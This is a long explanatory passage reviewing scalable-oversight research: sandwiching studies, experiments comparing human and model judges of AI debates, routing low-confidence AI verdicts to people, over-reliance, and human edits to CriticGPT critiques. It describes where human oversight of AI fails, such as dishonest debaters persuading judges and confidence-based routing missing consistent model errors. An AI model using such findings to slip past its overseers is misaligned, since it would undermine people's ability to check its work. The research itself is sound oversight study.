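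Chatbots have improved a lot since 2022, but people have not always benefited from the improvement. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran, in effect, a much larger version of the MMLU experiment, with 650 online workers and 396 questions. The workers answered some questions alone and others with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The table gives scores for workers who could use GPT-4o straight away. For the letter-only baseline, the model was given five examples and had to reply with just the letter of an option, while for the free-answer baseline it could reply in any form.

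| Subject | People alone | People with GPT-4o | GPT-4o, letter only | GPT-4o, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 92% | 74% | 99% |
| High-school maths | 41% | 70% | 49% | 85% |
| College maths | 28% | 52% | 44% | 73% |
| Physics | 55% | 84% | 96% | 97% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 79% | 80% | 72% |

In high-school maths, people scored 21 points above the letter-only baseline for deferral but 15 points below the free-answer one. The free-answer baseline is fairer because it uses what a person would see after pasting the question into a chatbot. Against that baseline, people scored significantly below GPT-4o in every subject except moral scenarios, where their seven-point lead was not significant.

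These people also did much worse than they could have done with the answer-or-defer rule. In high-school maths, their unassisted score of 41% gives k ≈ 0.21, and deferring to GPT-4o on the rest would bring their score to about 88%, but they scored 70%.

Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had got right in all 50 of its solo attempts. The model had given the person the right answer in only 36% of them, so most of the errors did not come from rejecting good advice. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. People often asked a related question or left out a number that the problem depended on. The website stopped them from copying and pasting the question, which Chang and colleagues justify by saying that people usually have a question in their head, not on a page. Letting people paste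 it would presumably have reduced the loss in accuracy.

A person who never disagrees with the model in a conversation can still do worse than if they had deferred to its standalone answer, because that answer may never appear in the conversation. The break-even condition counts such a case as a wrong override. To distinguish it from an actual override, an experimenter has to record the model's output in each conversation as well as its standalone answer.

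The same workers look much better when measured by uplift. Some of them answered each question alone before turning to the model. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. They also had more to add to the weaker model's answers. On moral scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49% with free answers and people using it scored 72%, 23 points more than they would have scored by deferring to it. But people alone had scored 79%, so there was no sign that the model had helped them.

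The gap was even larger for medical advice, Cotra's original example of a sandwiching task. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the cause might be and what to do about it. Doctors had already agreed on the right course of action and listed the relevant conditions. Some participants talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or their own knowledge.

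Given the full description, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than people without them. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as people without them.

The transcripts show where accuracy was lost. In their conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Many people then failed to pick the right suggestion. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. The conditions in people's final answers were relevant 39% of the time, barely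 better than a random choice from the models' suggestions. The scoring may exaggerate the gap, since one relevant condition was enough and the models had more chances to include one than people, who listed only 1.3 conditions on average.

Much more time and several stronger models did not remove the problem. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and a choice of models that included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These participants were about four times as accurate as people who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better still, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants were not getting the best out of them.

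Sandwiching also needs a model that is worse than the experts, and on some of these tests the models alone were probably better than the experts. Researchers can still find suitable tasks where the right answer depends on what a particular person wants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software requirements. A non-expert user guides a model in writing a program's specification, and an expert evaluator judges how well it matches what the user had in mind. The natural model-alone baseline is the specification the model writes from the user's first request. The user can add information that even a much stronger model lacks, because only the user knows what the program is for.

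## Comparing human and model judges of AI debates

The most direct way to test whether a debate needs a human judge is to have a model judge it too and compare their accuracy. Three experiments published between 2024 and 2026 allow this comparison, and their results differ widely. After debates, people were 12 points more accurate than model judges in the first experiment and about equally accurate in the second. In the third, the larger models were 21 to 38 points more accurate than people.

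### What the experimenter has to keep the same

A debater argues differently each time it runs, so two judges of the same question may read debates of very different quality. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, every human judge read a newly generated transcript, even if others had already judged that question. These differences mostly even out over hundreds of judgements, but without a shared transcript nobody can tell which judge assessed a particular debate better. The experimenters gave GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the transcripts that people had read, but they used the results to compare confidence.

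If a judge asks questions during a debate, a second judge who reads the transcript will also see those questions, which may reveal what the first judge was thinking. When the same experimenters trained a model judge on debates from Michael and colleagues' experiment, they deleted the human judge's final question from each debate, because judges had often written there which answer they were leaning towards.

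The order of the arguments matters too, at least for models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Carro and colleagues tested, was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Using a single fixed order could make this judge score far higher or far lower than people. The usual remedy is to have the model judge each debate twice, with the answers and debaters swapped the second time, as *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* does.

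Both judges also need the same access to the source text. This is hard to guarantee because a model may have read the text in training. Each judge's unaided accuracy is some evidence of what that judge already knew.

The hardest thing to match is how experimenters choose and prepare the judges. They usually pick a strong model and adjust its prompt until it judges sensibly. They may also screen people, train them and drop the weaker judges. The experiment then compares one prepared model with one prepared group of people, and different choices about either could change the result.

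### Debates about hidden stories

The first experiment used hard QuALITY questions. Each question had two answer options and was about a story that only the debaters could read. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that wrote 16 drafts of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Each consultant argued for an assigned answer.

| Condition | People | Model judge | People's lead |
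|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| After consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| After debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

People were better judges than the model in every condition. But debate added 28 points to both scores, so it didn't widen people's lead. On these figures, people didn't make better use of the debates than the model did.

In consultancy, by contrast, people gained 18 points and the model only six. The experimenters found that model judges tended to believe what they read, including quotations that the software had marked as unverified. Human judgement may therefore have contributed more where there was no opponent to object.

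The two 28-point gains may match partly by coincidence. People's unaided score comes from 480 judgements on 24 questions, while their scores after debate and consultancy come from 953 judgements on 47 other questions. People gained more from debate than the table shows if the 24 questions were easier to guess than the 47, and less if they were harder.

A model judge that simply read the story and answered scored 92.5%, 4.5 points more than people who judged debates without the story. This comparison also mixes question sets, since the 92.5% probably comes from a larger set of 400 questions on which the experimenters also tested models. People judged only 47 questions, so the gap could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that people who judged these debates improved on the model's own reading of the story, even though they clearly did better than a model that judged debates without it.

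### How 30 judges became 21

The experimenters recruited 30 fluent English speakers as judges through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, so the judges were far from a random sample. Each earned $35 an hour. In the first week, the judges answered 24 practice questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each one. In the second week, they answered 24 hard questions about stories and got no feedback.

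The experimenters then removed the quarter of judges who agreed least with the others, and everyone whose written explanations were poor, which left 21 people. They did not select for accuracy, because nobody would have the right answers in real oversight. They later found that ranking the judges by agreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so the filter had removed many of the less accurate judges and would have raised the human scores.

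The remaining judges played a calibration game for an hour or two to learn to state how sure they were. They then judged debates and consultancies in trial runs for five weeks before the main test began.

The experimenters prepared the model judge by rewriting its prompt several times, since at first it accepted invented quotations as readily as genuine ones, but they gave it no worked examples in the main comparison. In separate tests, a few examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points, and taking the majority of several votes raised it by four. Either change might have closed a third to a half of the humans' 12-point lead. The comparison was therefore between practised people and an unpractised model from 2023, and the lead probably overstates how much being human mattered.

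### Judges who ask questions

The experimenters also tested whether people contribute anything before the verdict. In static debates, the judge read a finished transcript of three rounds. In interactive debates, the judge could write to the debaters after each of the first two rounds to ask for clarification or point out a problem, and the debaters replied in the next round.

Human judges were exactly as accurate when they could question the debaters as when they could not. This surprised the experimenters, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Any contribution the human judges made seems to have come from weighing the finished arguments. Model judges also did no better when they could ask questions, and tended to do worse.

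Static consultancy gave part of the human judge's job to a model. GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and a person read the exchange and gave the verdict. In interactive consultancy, the person also asked the questions. The experimenters found no significant difference between the two versions, so the model's questions seem to have been about as useful as a person's.

The causes of the judges' mistakes may explain why questions helped so little. The experimenters reviewed all 161 wrong verdicts and noted the causes, sometimes several for one verdict. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. A judge who hasn't read the story can't ask for a better passage without knowing it exists. In a quarter of those debates, the judge misread the transcript or overlooked key evidence, which more questions would not necessarily fix. In consultancies, however,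 the judge had to ask questions to draw out the evidence, and failing to do so contributed to 74% of the errors.

This result weakens Michael and colleagues' suggestion that their debates helped, and Parrish and colleagues' did not, partly because their judges could ask questions. It doesn't affect their other explanations, because those also apply to static debates.

Human judges may have relied more on the quotations than on the reasoning around them. In a survey partway through the trial runs, 13 of the 16 judges who replied said they decided mostly from the quotations. Model judges were more accurate when they saw only the quotations than when they also saw the arguments, because the arguments gave the dishonest debater more room to persuade. The experimenters did not test people with quotations alone, so it isn't clear how much of the human judges' 88% accuracy depended on weighing arguments.

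### Contested claims about COVID-19

In the second experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges decided whether statements about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds and could cite sources the judge did not have. The researchers supplied both reliable sources and misinformation, so the debater arguing for the wrong verdict also had sources to cite.

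People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. The researchers also had models judge the same claims:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

The first three scores are practically the same, but the margin of error on the difference between two of them would be about six points even if every judgement were independent and the models judged as many debates as people did. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest lead for either people or models.

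Two judges can be equally accurate and still disagree on many claims. GPT-4o without a persona gave the same verdict as the human judge on 67.9% of the debated claims, compared with about 58% if their errors had been independent. Given their scores, both must have been wrong on roughly 14% of the claims. On another 32%, one was right and the other wrong, split almost evenly. Part of this disagreement is noise, since two people would also disagree on some claims. The debates probably also differed, because the judge's questions shaped what the debaters said.

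For the persona conditions, the researchers described one of the human participants to GPT-4o, including age, education, politics and opinions about COVID-19, and told it to judge as that person. This raised its accuracy by about eight points and made it significantly more accurate than people. With personas, the model agreed with its human counterpart on 66.1% of debated claims, slightly less often than without them, so the agreement figures don't support the idea that personas helped by making the model judge more like a person.

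The experiment doesn't show why personas helped, and the effect may not generalize. Carro and colleagues later gave models beliefs in a similar way, and those models ended up about as accurate as people. Still, the persona result shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of model judge. By changing only the prompt, an experimenter could report either that people and GPT-4o judge equally well or that GPT-4o is eight points better.

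Here too, the researchers selected their human judges. They surveyed 650 people and chose 68 who answered carefully and held either mainstream or sceptical views. After the consultancy sessions, they kept the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully to judge the debates. These judges had also practised on several consultancies, so a random group would probably have scored somewhat lower than 70.1%.

### A larger gain and a lower score

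The third experiment, by Carro and colleagues (October 2026), had 507 human participants in five conditions. The judge had to decide which of two statements was true. The statements were about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. The debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, wrote at most 100 words a turn and had no source text hidden from the judge. Each person judged only one debate.

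The table compares the 92 people in the standard debate condition with models that judged the same set of debates. The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | 1.0 |
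| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | below 0.01 |

People gained the most from debate but still finished below every model except Gemma-3-4B. Carro and colleagues conclude from the gains that debate is a promising way for people to oversee AI, and that its benefits may not extend to weaker AI judges. However, GPT-5.2 was more likely to be right without a debate than the human judges were after seeing one.

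A judge who starts at 85% accuracy can't gain more than 15 percentage points, so the size of the gain is also a poor measure of how well a judge used the debate. Counting changes of mind is more informative. Of the 54 people who were wrong at first, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while four of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong one. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 wrong answers (43%) and changed two of its 168 right answers (1%) to wrong ones. It did better than people on both measures, although its gain in accuracy was a third as large.

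These counts also show that the p-values rest on little data. Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the judges who changed their answer. Among the human judges, 19 changed for the better and four for the worse. This gives p ≈ 0.003 before the adjustment, which is fairly strong evidence that debate helped.

The p-value for GPT-5.2 is too low, because the test treats its 198 judgements as independent. They cover only about 100 pairs of statements, since GPT-5.2 judged each debate in both argument orders. If it usually changed its answer in both orders or neither, the 13 changes in one direction and two in the other amount to something like seven and one, which would not be significant even without the adjustment. The same problem affects Claude Sonnet 4, whose decline was already not significant after the adjustment. The debates may have helped GPT-5.2 and harmed Claude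 Sonnet 4, but neither effect is certain.

### A better estimate of what people gained

The 16-point gain for people is probably an overestimate, because two other groups who read the same kind of debate and answered the same kind of question gained less. The 127 people who would later talk to each other gained 11 points, from 52.0% to 63.0%. The 105 who would later talk to two models gained 3.8 points, from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither gain was significant after adjustment.

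Across the three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, so the benefit is very unlikely to be chance, but it is about ten points instead of 16. The standard group started much lower than the others. If that was partly bad luck in guessing, its score would have tended to rise on a second attempt even without a useful debate.

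Carro and colleagues also tried to start models at the same level as people by telling each model to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. This lowered the larger models' accuracy before the debate to 50–54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained ten points from the debate, about as much as people did, and GPT-4o gained seven. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. People's larger gain therefore seems to come partly from their lower starting point. However, the instructions imitated ignorance imperfectly, because the models still knew the facts and were told both to stay in character and to give in to strong arguments.

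Carro and colleagues chose not to report how often Claude Opus 4.5, their debater, would pick the right statement by itself. They reasonably argue that a debater also needs other abilities, such as arguing persuasively for a statement it would label false, but without that figure we can't tell how much the judges gained over deferring to the model. The five larger judge models scored between 85% and 93% unaided, and they chose Opus 4.5 as the debater because it does better than the judge models on standard benchmarks. If it would have scored 90%, the human judges finished more than 30 points below what they would have scored by deferring to it.

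All of these scores depend on an answer key that Carro and colleagues wrote and no subject experts checked. Mistakes in the key would matter most for the models near the top of the table, where a few questions separate one judge from the next.

### Groups of human judges

Because a single person may be a weak judge, Carro and colleagues tested voting by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures only slightly, to 45.8% and 65.3%, a difference of two groups in each case. The gain from before to after the debate was significant with both methods (p = 0.028).

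This is about what one would expect from three people who make mistakes independently. If each is right 59% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time. Even the weighted vote scored about 20 points lower than GPT-5.2 did alone, without a debate.

Voting improved accuracy more in the story experiment, where individual judges were already right 88% of the time. Pooling up to six judgements per question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. The model that read the story scored 92.5%, but a fair comparison would pool several of its answers too. Each human judge had also read a different debate on the same question, so part of the improvement may come from having several debates, since an honest debater who picks a poor quotation in one may pick a better one in another. The experimenters did not establish how much of the improvement came from the people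 and how much from the debates.

Group discussion did not measurably add to the benefit of voting. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who had read a debate talked in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Among people who talked to two models with opposing views, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change, and confidence also rose. An organisation that uses several reviewers should therefore probably collect their verdicts before they talk to each other.

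Panels of models gained less from voting. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs went from 50.5% to 53.8% after a debate, and seven copies from 52.5% to 56.3%, but neither gain was significant. Copies of one model probably share too many mistakes. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, but slightly lowered it in panels of seven copies of one model. These panels are a poor guide to how ordinary models would vote, because the experimenters had given about half the members a false belief.

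In both experiments, people's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. In static debates about stories, people were at least 75% sure on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, participants who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time.

### Why people lead in one experiment and models in another

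The judges' prior knowledge is the most likely explanation. Neither people nor GPT-4-Turbo knew much about the hidden stories, while the larger models in Carro and colleagues' experiment already knew most of the answers. In both experiments, debate mostly preserved the judges' initial ranking. People led GPT-4-Turbo by 12 points both before and after the debates about stories. In the debates about science and technology, GPT-5.2's lead over people shrank from 44 points to 33. The small open models were the exception, as Gemma-3-4B lost its 31-point lead after debate.

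One of Carro and colleagues' debates shows how much a judge's prior knowledge can matter. The question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only paid for research and then lost interest. One debater said the ban had kept Concorde off profitable American routes. The other replied that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, so there was nothing to ban. A judge can dismiss the second argument at once if they know that Concorde flew, but otherwise they have no way to check either debater's confident account.

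The kind of evidence may therefore also matter. In the debates about stories, judges could reason from verified quotations, and people were 88% accurate after debate. Their accuracy was 70% in the COVID-19 debates, where debaters cited sources that judges could not inspect, some of which were misinformation. It was 58% in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where debaters had only their own assertions. This pattern fits the idea that people judge well when they have reliable evidence, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

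Model judges have also improved. The story experiment used models from 2023, the COVID-19 experiment mainly used one from 2024, and Carro and colleagues' experiment used several newer ones. A current model might judge debates about stories much better than GPT-4-Turbo did, which could eliminate people's 12-point lead. Even among older models, prior knowledge can't fully explain the results, since GPT-4o was level with people on COVID-19 and 27 points ahead of them on science and technology after a debate.

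The human judges differed just as much. The 21 people who judged debates about stories had passed a filter and practised for weeks. The 51 COVID-19 judges had passed a screening and done several consultancies. Carro and colleagues' participants came from a general recruitment website and judged one debate each, so they had no chance to learn what a misleading argument looks like. These differences in selection and practice probably explain some of the 30-point difference between the human scores in the first and third experiments, although the questions differed too.

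The chance to ask questions is a less likely explanation. Carro and colleagues' judges could not ask any, but people who judged static debates about stories without asking questions scored as well as those who could ask them.

Debate may also do little for model judges when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. In tests that preceded the first experiment's use of hidden stories, GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten ordinary benchmarks. On nine of the ten, it scored lower than when it answered directly. GPT-4's arguments did not help Claude 2, a weaker model, on MMLU either. Kenton and colleagues' mixed results on questions without a hidden text also suggest that debate helps little in such cases.

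An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving a current model and a group of trained people the same transcripts, about stories that neither has read. If people still do better, practice or human judgement must give them something that newer models lack. If the model does better, the 2024 result mainly reflected GPT-4-Turbo's weakness as a judge. The experimenter could then repeat the comparison with untrained people to find out how much of any human lead comes from selection and practice.

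## Finding the cases where human judgement corrects the model

An average can hide the cases where people correct the model, so researchers find them by comparing people's answers with the model's on each question. They then look for a way to predict which questions to give to people.

### What an average leaves out

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions about subjects such as deceptive AI behaviour, unsafe robot tasks and cultural knowledge. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. That answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

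| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity and the 15.5% the risk, which are the corrections and wrong overrides in the break-even condition. Replacing all of Sonnet's answers with people's would lower accuracy by 2.8 points, but someone who always chose the right answer when the two differed would score 78.0%.

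The 78.0% overstates what people can contribute, because some of their right answers are lucky guesses. If every question had two options, a coin toss would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, and someone who always knew whether to use Sonnet's answer or the coin's would score about 83%. Many of the questions were harder to guess than a two-option question. Even so, a large potential gain from choosing between answers doesn't prove that people have any skill.

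Patterns in the disagreements are better evidence. In one set of questions, people and Sonnet judged whether a household robot should carry out a task. On tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe ones that people accepted. People were also more cautious in general, and refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, but they were still right in most of the disagreements.

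People also complemented Sonnet better than a second model did. Human errors correlated with model errors at 0.41, while the correlation between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 0.60. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. Because models tend to share errors, this may have favoured people somewhat.

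Splitting questions by whether the model was right requires an answer key, so it works only in experiments. In ordinary use, judges need another way to identify doubtful answers, and the obvious candidate is the model's own confidence.

### Sending doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to users. They built an AI rater from Gemini 1.5 Pro, now several generations old, that searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict of the rest. They measured the rater's confidence as the share of those remaining outputs that agreed with the majority. Specially trained fact-checkers provided the reference verdicts.

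The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. Online workers without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote of five or six workers (84.7% according to an appendix). By either figure, having people rate every sentence instead would have lowered accuracy.

But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3%. Jain and colleagues used people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI rater's for all the others, a procedure known as routing, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the evidence that the AI rater had found, their majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

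The gain depends on how many sentences people receive and how much better they are on those sentences:

gain from routing = share sent to people × (people's accuracy on that share − model's accuracy on that share)

The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the set, so the gains are:

- without help: 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points
- with evidence: 0.146 × (84.5 − 60.5) = 3.5 points

Adding these to 87.7% gives the reported totals, apart from rounding. Across the whole set, people without help added about 30 correct verdicts, and people with evidence added about 67.

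Routing could not correct most of the AI rater's errors. The rater made about 236, and roughly 111 of them were among the 280 doubtful sentences. It was more confident about the other 125, so people's verdicts on those sentences were never used. Even if people had judged every doubtful sentence correctly, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same 1,918 sentences, so the measured gain is probably somewhat too large. Other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI rater alone, so it is unlikely that the whole improvement came from a lucky choice of threshold.

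### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which kind of help worked best by showing nine groups of people different parts of the AI rater's output and giving a tenth group no help. The groups averaged 72 people. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences, before any voting. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
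|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| One-turn debate | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

Jain and colleagues use these figures to measure two kinds of mistake. Under-reliance is how often people are wrong when the AI is right. It was 21% when people saw only the evidence and 14% when they also saw the reasoning and verdict. Over-reliance is how much less accurate people with help are than people without it when the AI is wrong about a sentence. Evidence alone caused none, but adding the reasoning and verdict lowered accuracy on those sentences by about 16 percentage points.

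Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Showing the verdict with the AI's confidence, but without the evidence, caused significant over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone lowered accuracy when the verdict was wrong, but not significantly. Confirmation bias, which Recchia and colleagues blamed for similar overconfidence, may partly explain the over-reliance.

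Evidence may have been safer partly because it can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. If the AI finds a page with the right date but misreads it, a person who sees only the page can still reach the right verdict. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of over-reliance depends on the AI's final verdict and doesn't distinguish good evidence from bad.

In the debate condition, people saw one case for calling the sentence accurate and another for calling it inaccurate, each with its own evidence. This did not significantly help or harm them. The material was twice as long as in any other condition, so people may have ignored it. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue both sides, which makes this a weak test of debate.

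Paying for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance. In further groups, people could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Among people without help, the bonus raised accuracy on the AI's errors from 61.4% to 67.1%, but not overall accuracy. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were still much less accurate on its errors than people without help.

Practice made more difference. In a later round, individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly. Showing them the whole output, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%, from 74.1% without help.

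Routing still worked with these practised people, reaching 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. This makes the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% harder to attribute to the evidence. The 89.3% came from the first round, while the people who produced the 91.3% could have taken part in previous rounds, and Jain and colleagues suggest that practice may partly explain the higher score.

### Where people are better than the model

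Routing succeeded on sentences where people were already more accurate than the AI rater. The review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues shows a similar pattern, although human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

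Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so someone with poor judgement could override a correct answer. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

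The type of task also mattered. Teams lost accuracy when they had to choose among fixed options (−0.27), as judges in debates do. The average was positive for tasks such as writing or making images (0.19), but not clearly different from zero. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' results, where the reasoning and verdict helped on some sentences and hurt about as much on others.

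Most of the AI systems in that review were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to collect 420 papers and to read and summarise the experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, a difference of −0.35. The second comparison uses much less data, because only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone. Without the outliers, that difference shrinks to −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

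Results were better in experiments where people and the AI handled different parts of the task. Those experiments probably differed in other ways too, so the division of work may not explain the better results. Many of the models in the 420 papers are probably well behind today's best, because peer review takes time.

### People who edit an AI critic

A single accuracy score can also hide people's contribution when they improve one aspect of the work but not another. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model they trained to point out errors in code. For part of its training, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written.

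The researchers compared critiques by CriticGPT, by contractors and by the two together. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. In the combined condition, they started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who had written them.

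CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. But these critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, so the contractors added nothing to the model as measured by bugs caught.

The contractors did, however, remove false alarms. CriticGPT often reported bugs that did not exist or flagged trivial issues. Critiques that contractors wrote with CriticGPT had fewer of these problems than CriticGPT's own, though more than those the contractors wrote alone. The contractors' edits may explain this, since they often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added new ones.

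A model can also avoid false alarms by making fewer comments, but then it misses more real bugs. McAleese and colleagues varied the length of CriticGPT's critiques to measure this trade-off. The combined critiques did better than CriticGPT's own at every length they tried, so the people could tell, at least some of the time, which comments were wrong.

The raters came from the same pool of contractors as the people whose critiques they rated, so they may have missed some of the same errors. The code samples were also short, and critics built on newer models may raise fewer false alarms for people to remove. This 2024 result shows one way people can contribute, but it doesn't show how much they would contribute today.

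### Repeating the test with newer models

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, extended Jain and colleagues' method to nine datasets and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used 40% of the questions to choose the routing thresholds and the rest to test them, which avoids the main weakness of the original experiment.

On the 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. Between 93% and 99% of the answers still came from the model. The experiment was far too small to detect such a difference reliably, so it can't show whether routing helped.

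People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so there were errors to correct, but selecting the questions where the model was least confident was not a good way to find them. On those test questions, people were right 35.2% of the time and GPT-5-mini 37.7%, so the questions were hard for both. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people were 11 points better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about.

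Shi and colleagues then tried routing with Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, testing 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human condition. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing scored 0.3 points below the better single source on average. Some combinations did succeed. Across the whole test set, the best rule for combining Sonnet with people who had no help scored 68.0%, one point above Sonnet alone.

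Routing works only if the model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Good calibration does not guarantee this. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not indicate which answers to check. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on questions about deception.

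The robot tasks show the same problem. On 39 unsafe tasks in the test set, people were right and Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. Its confidence was therefore at the maximum, so the rule that picked the more confident party kept its answer. Routing by confidence misses the errors that a model makes consistently.

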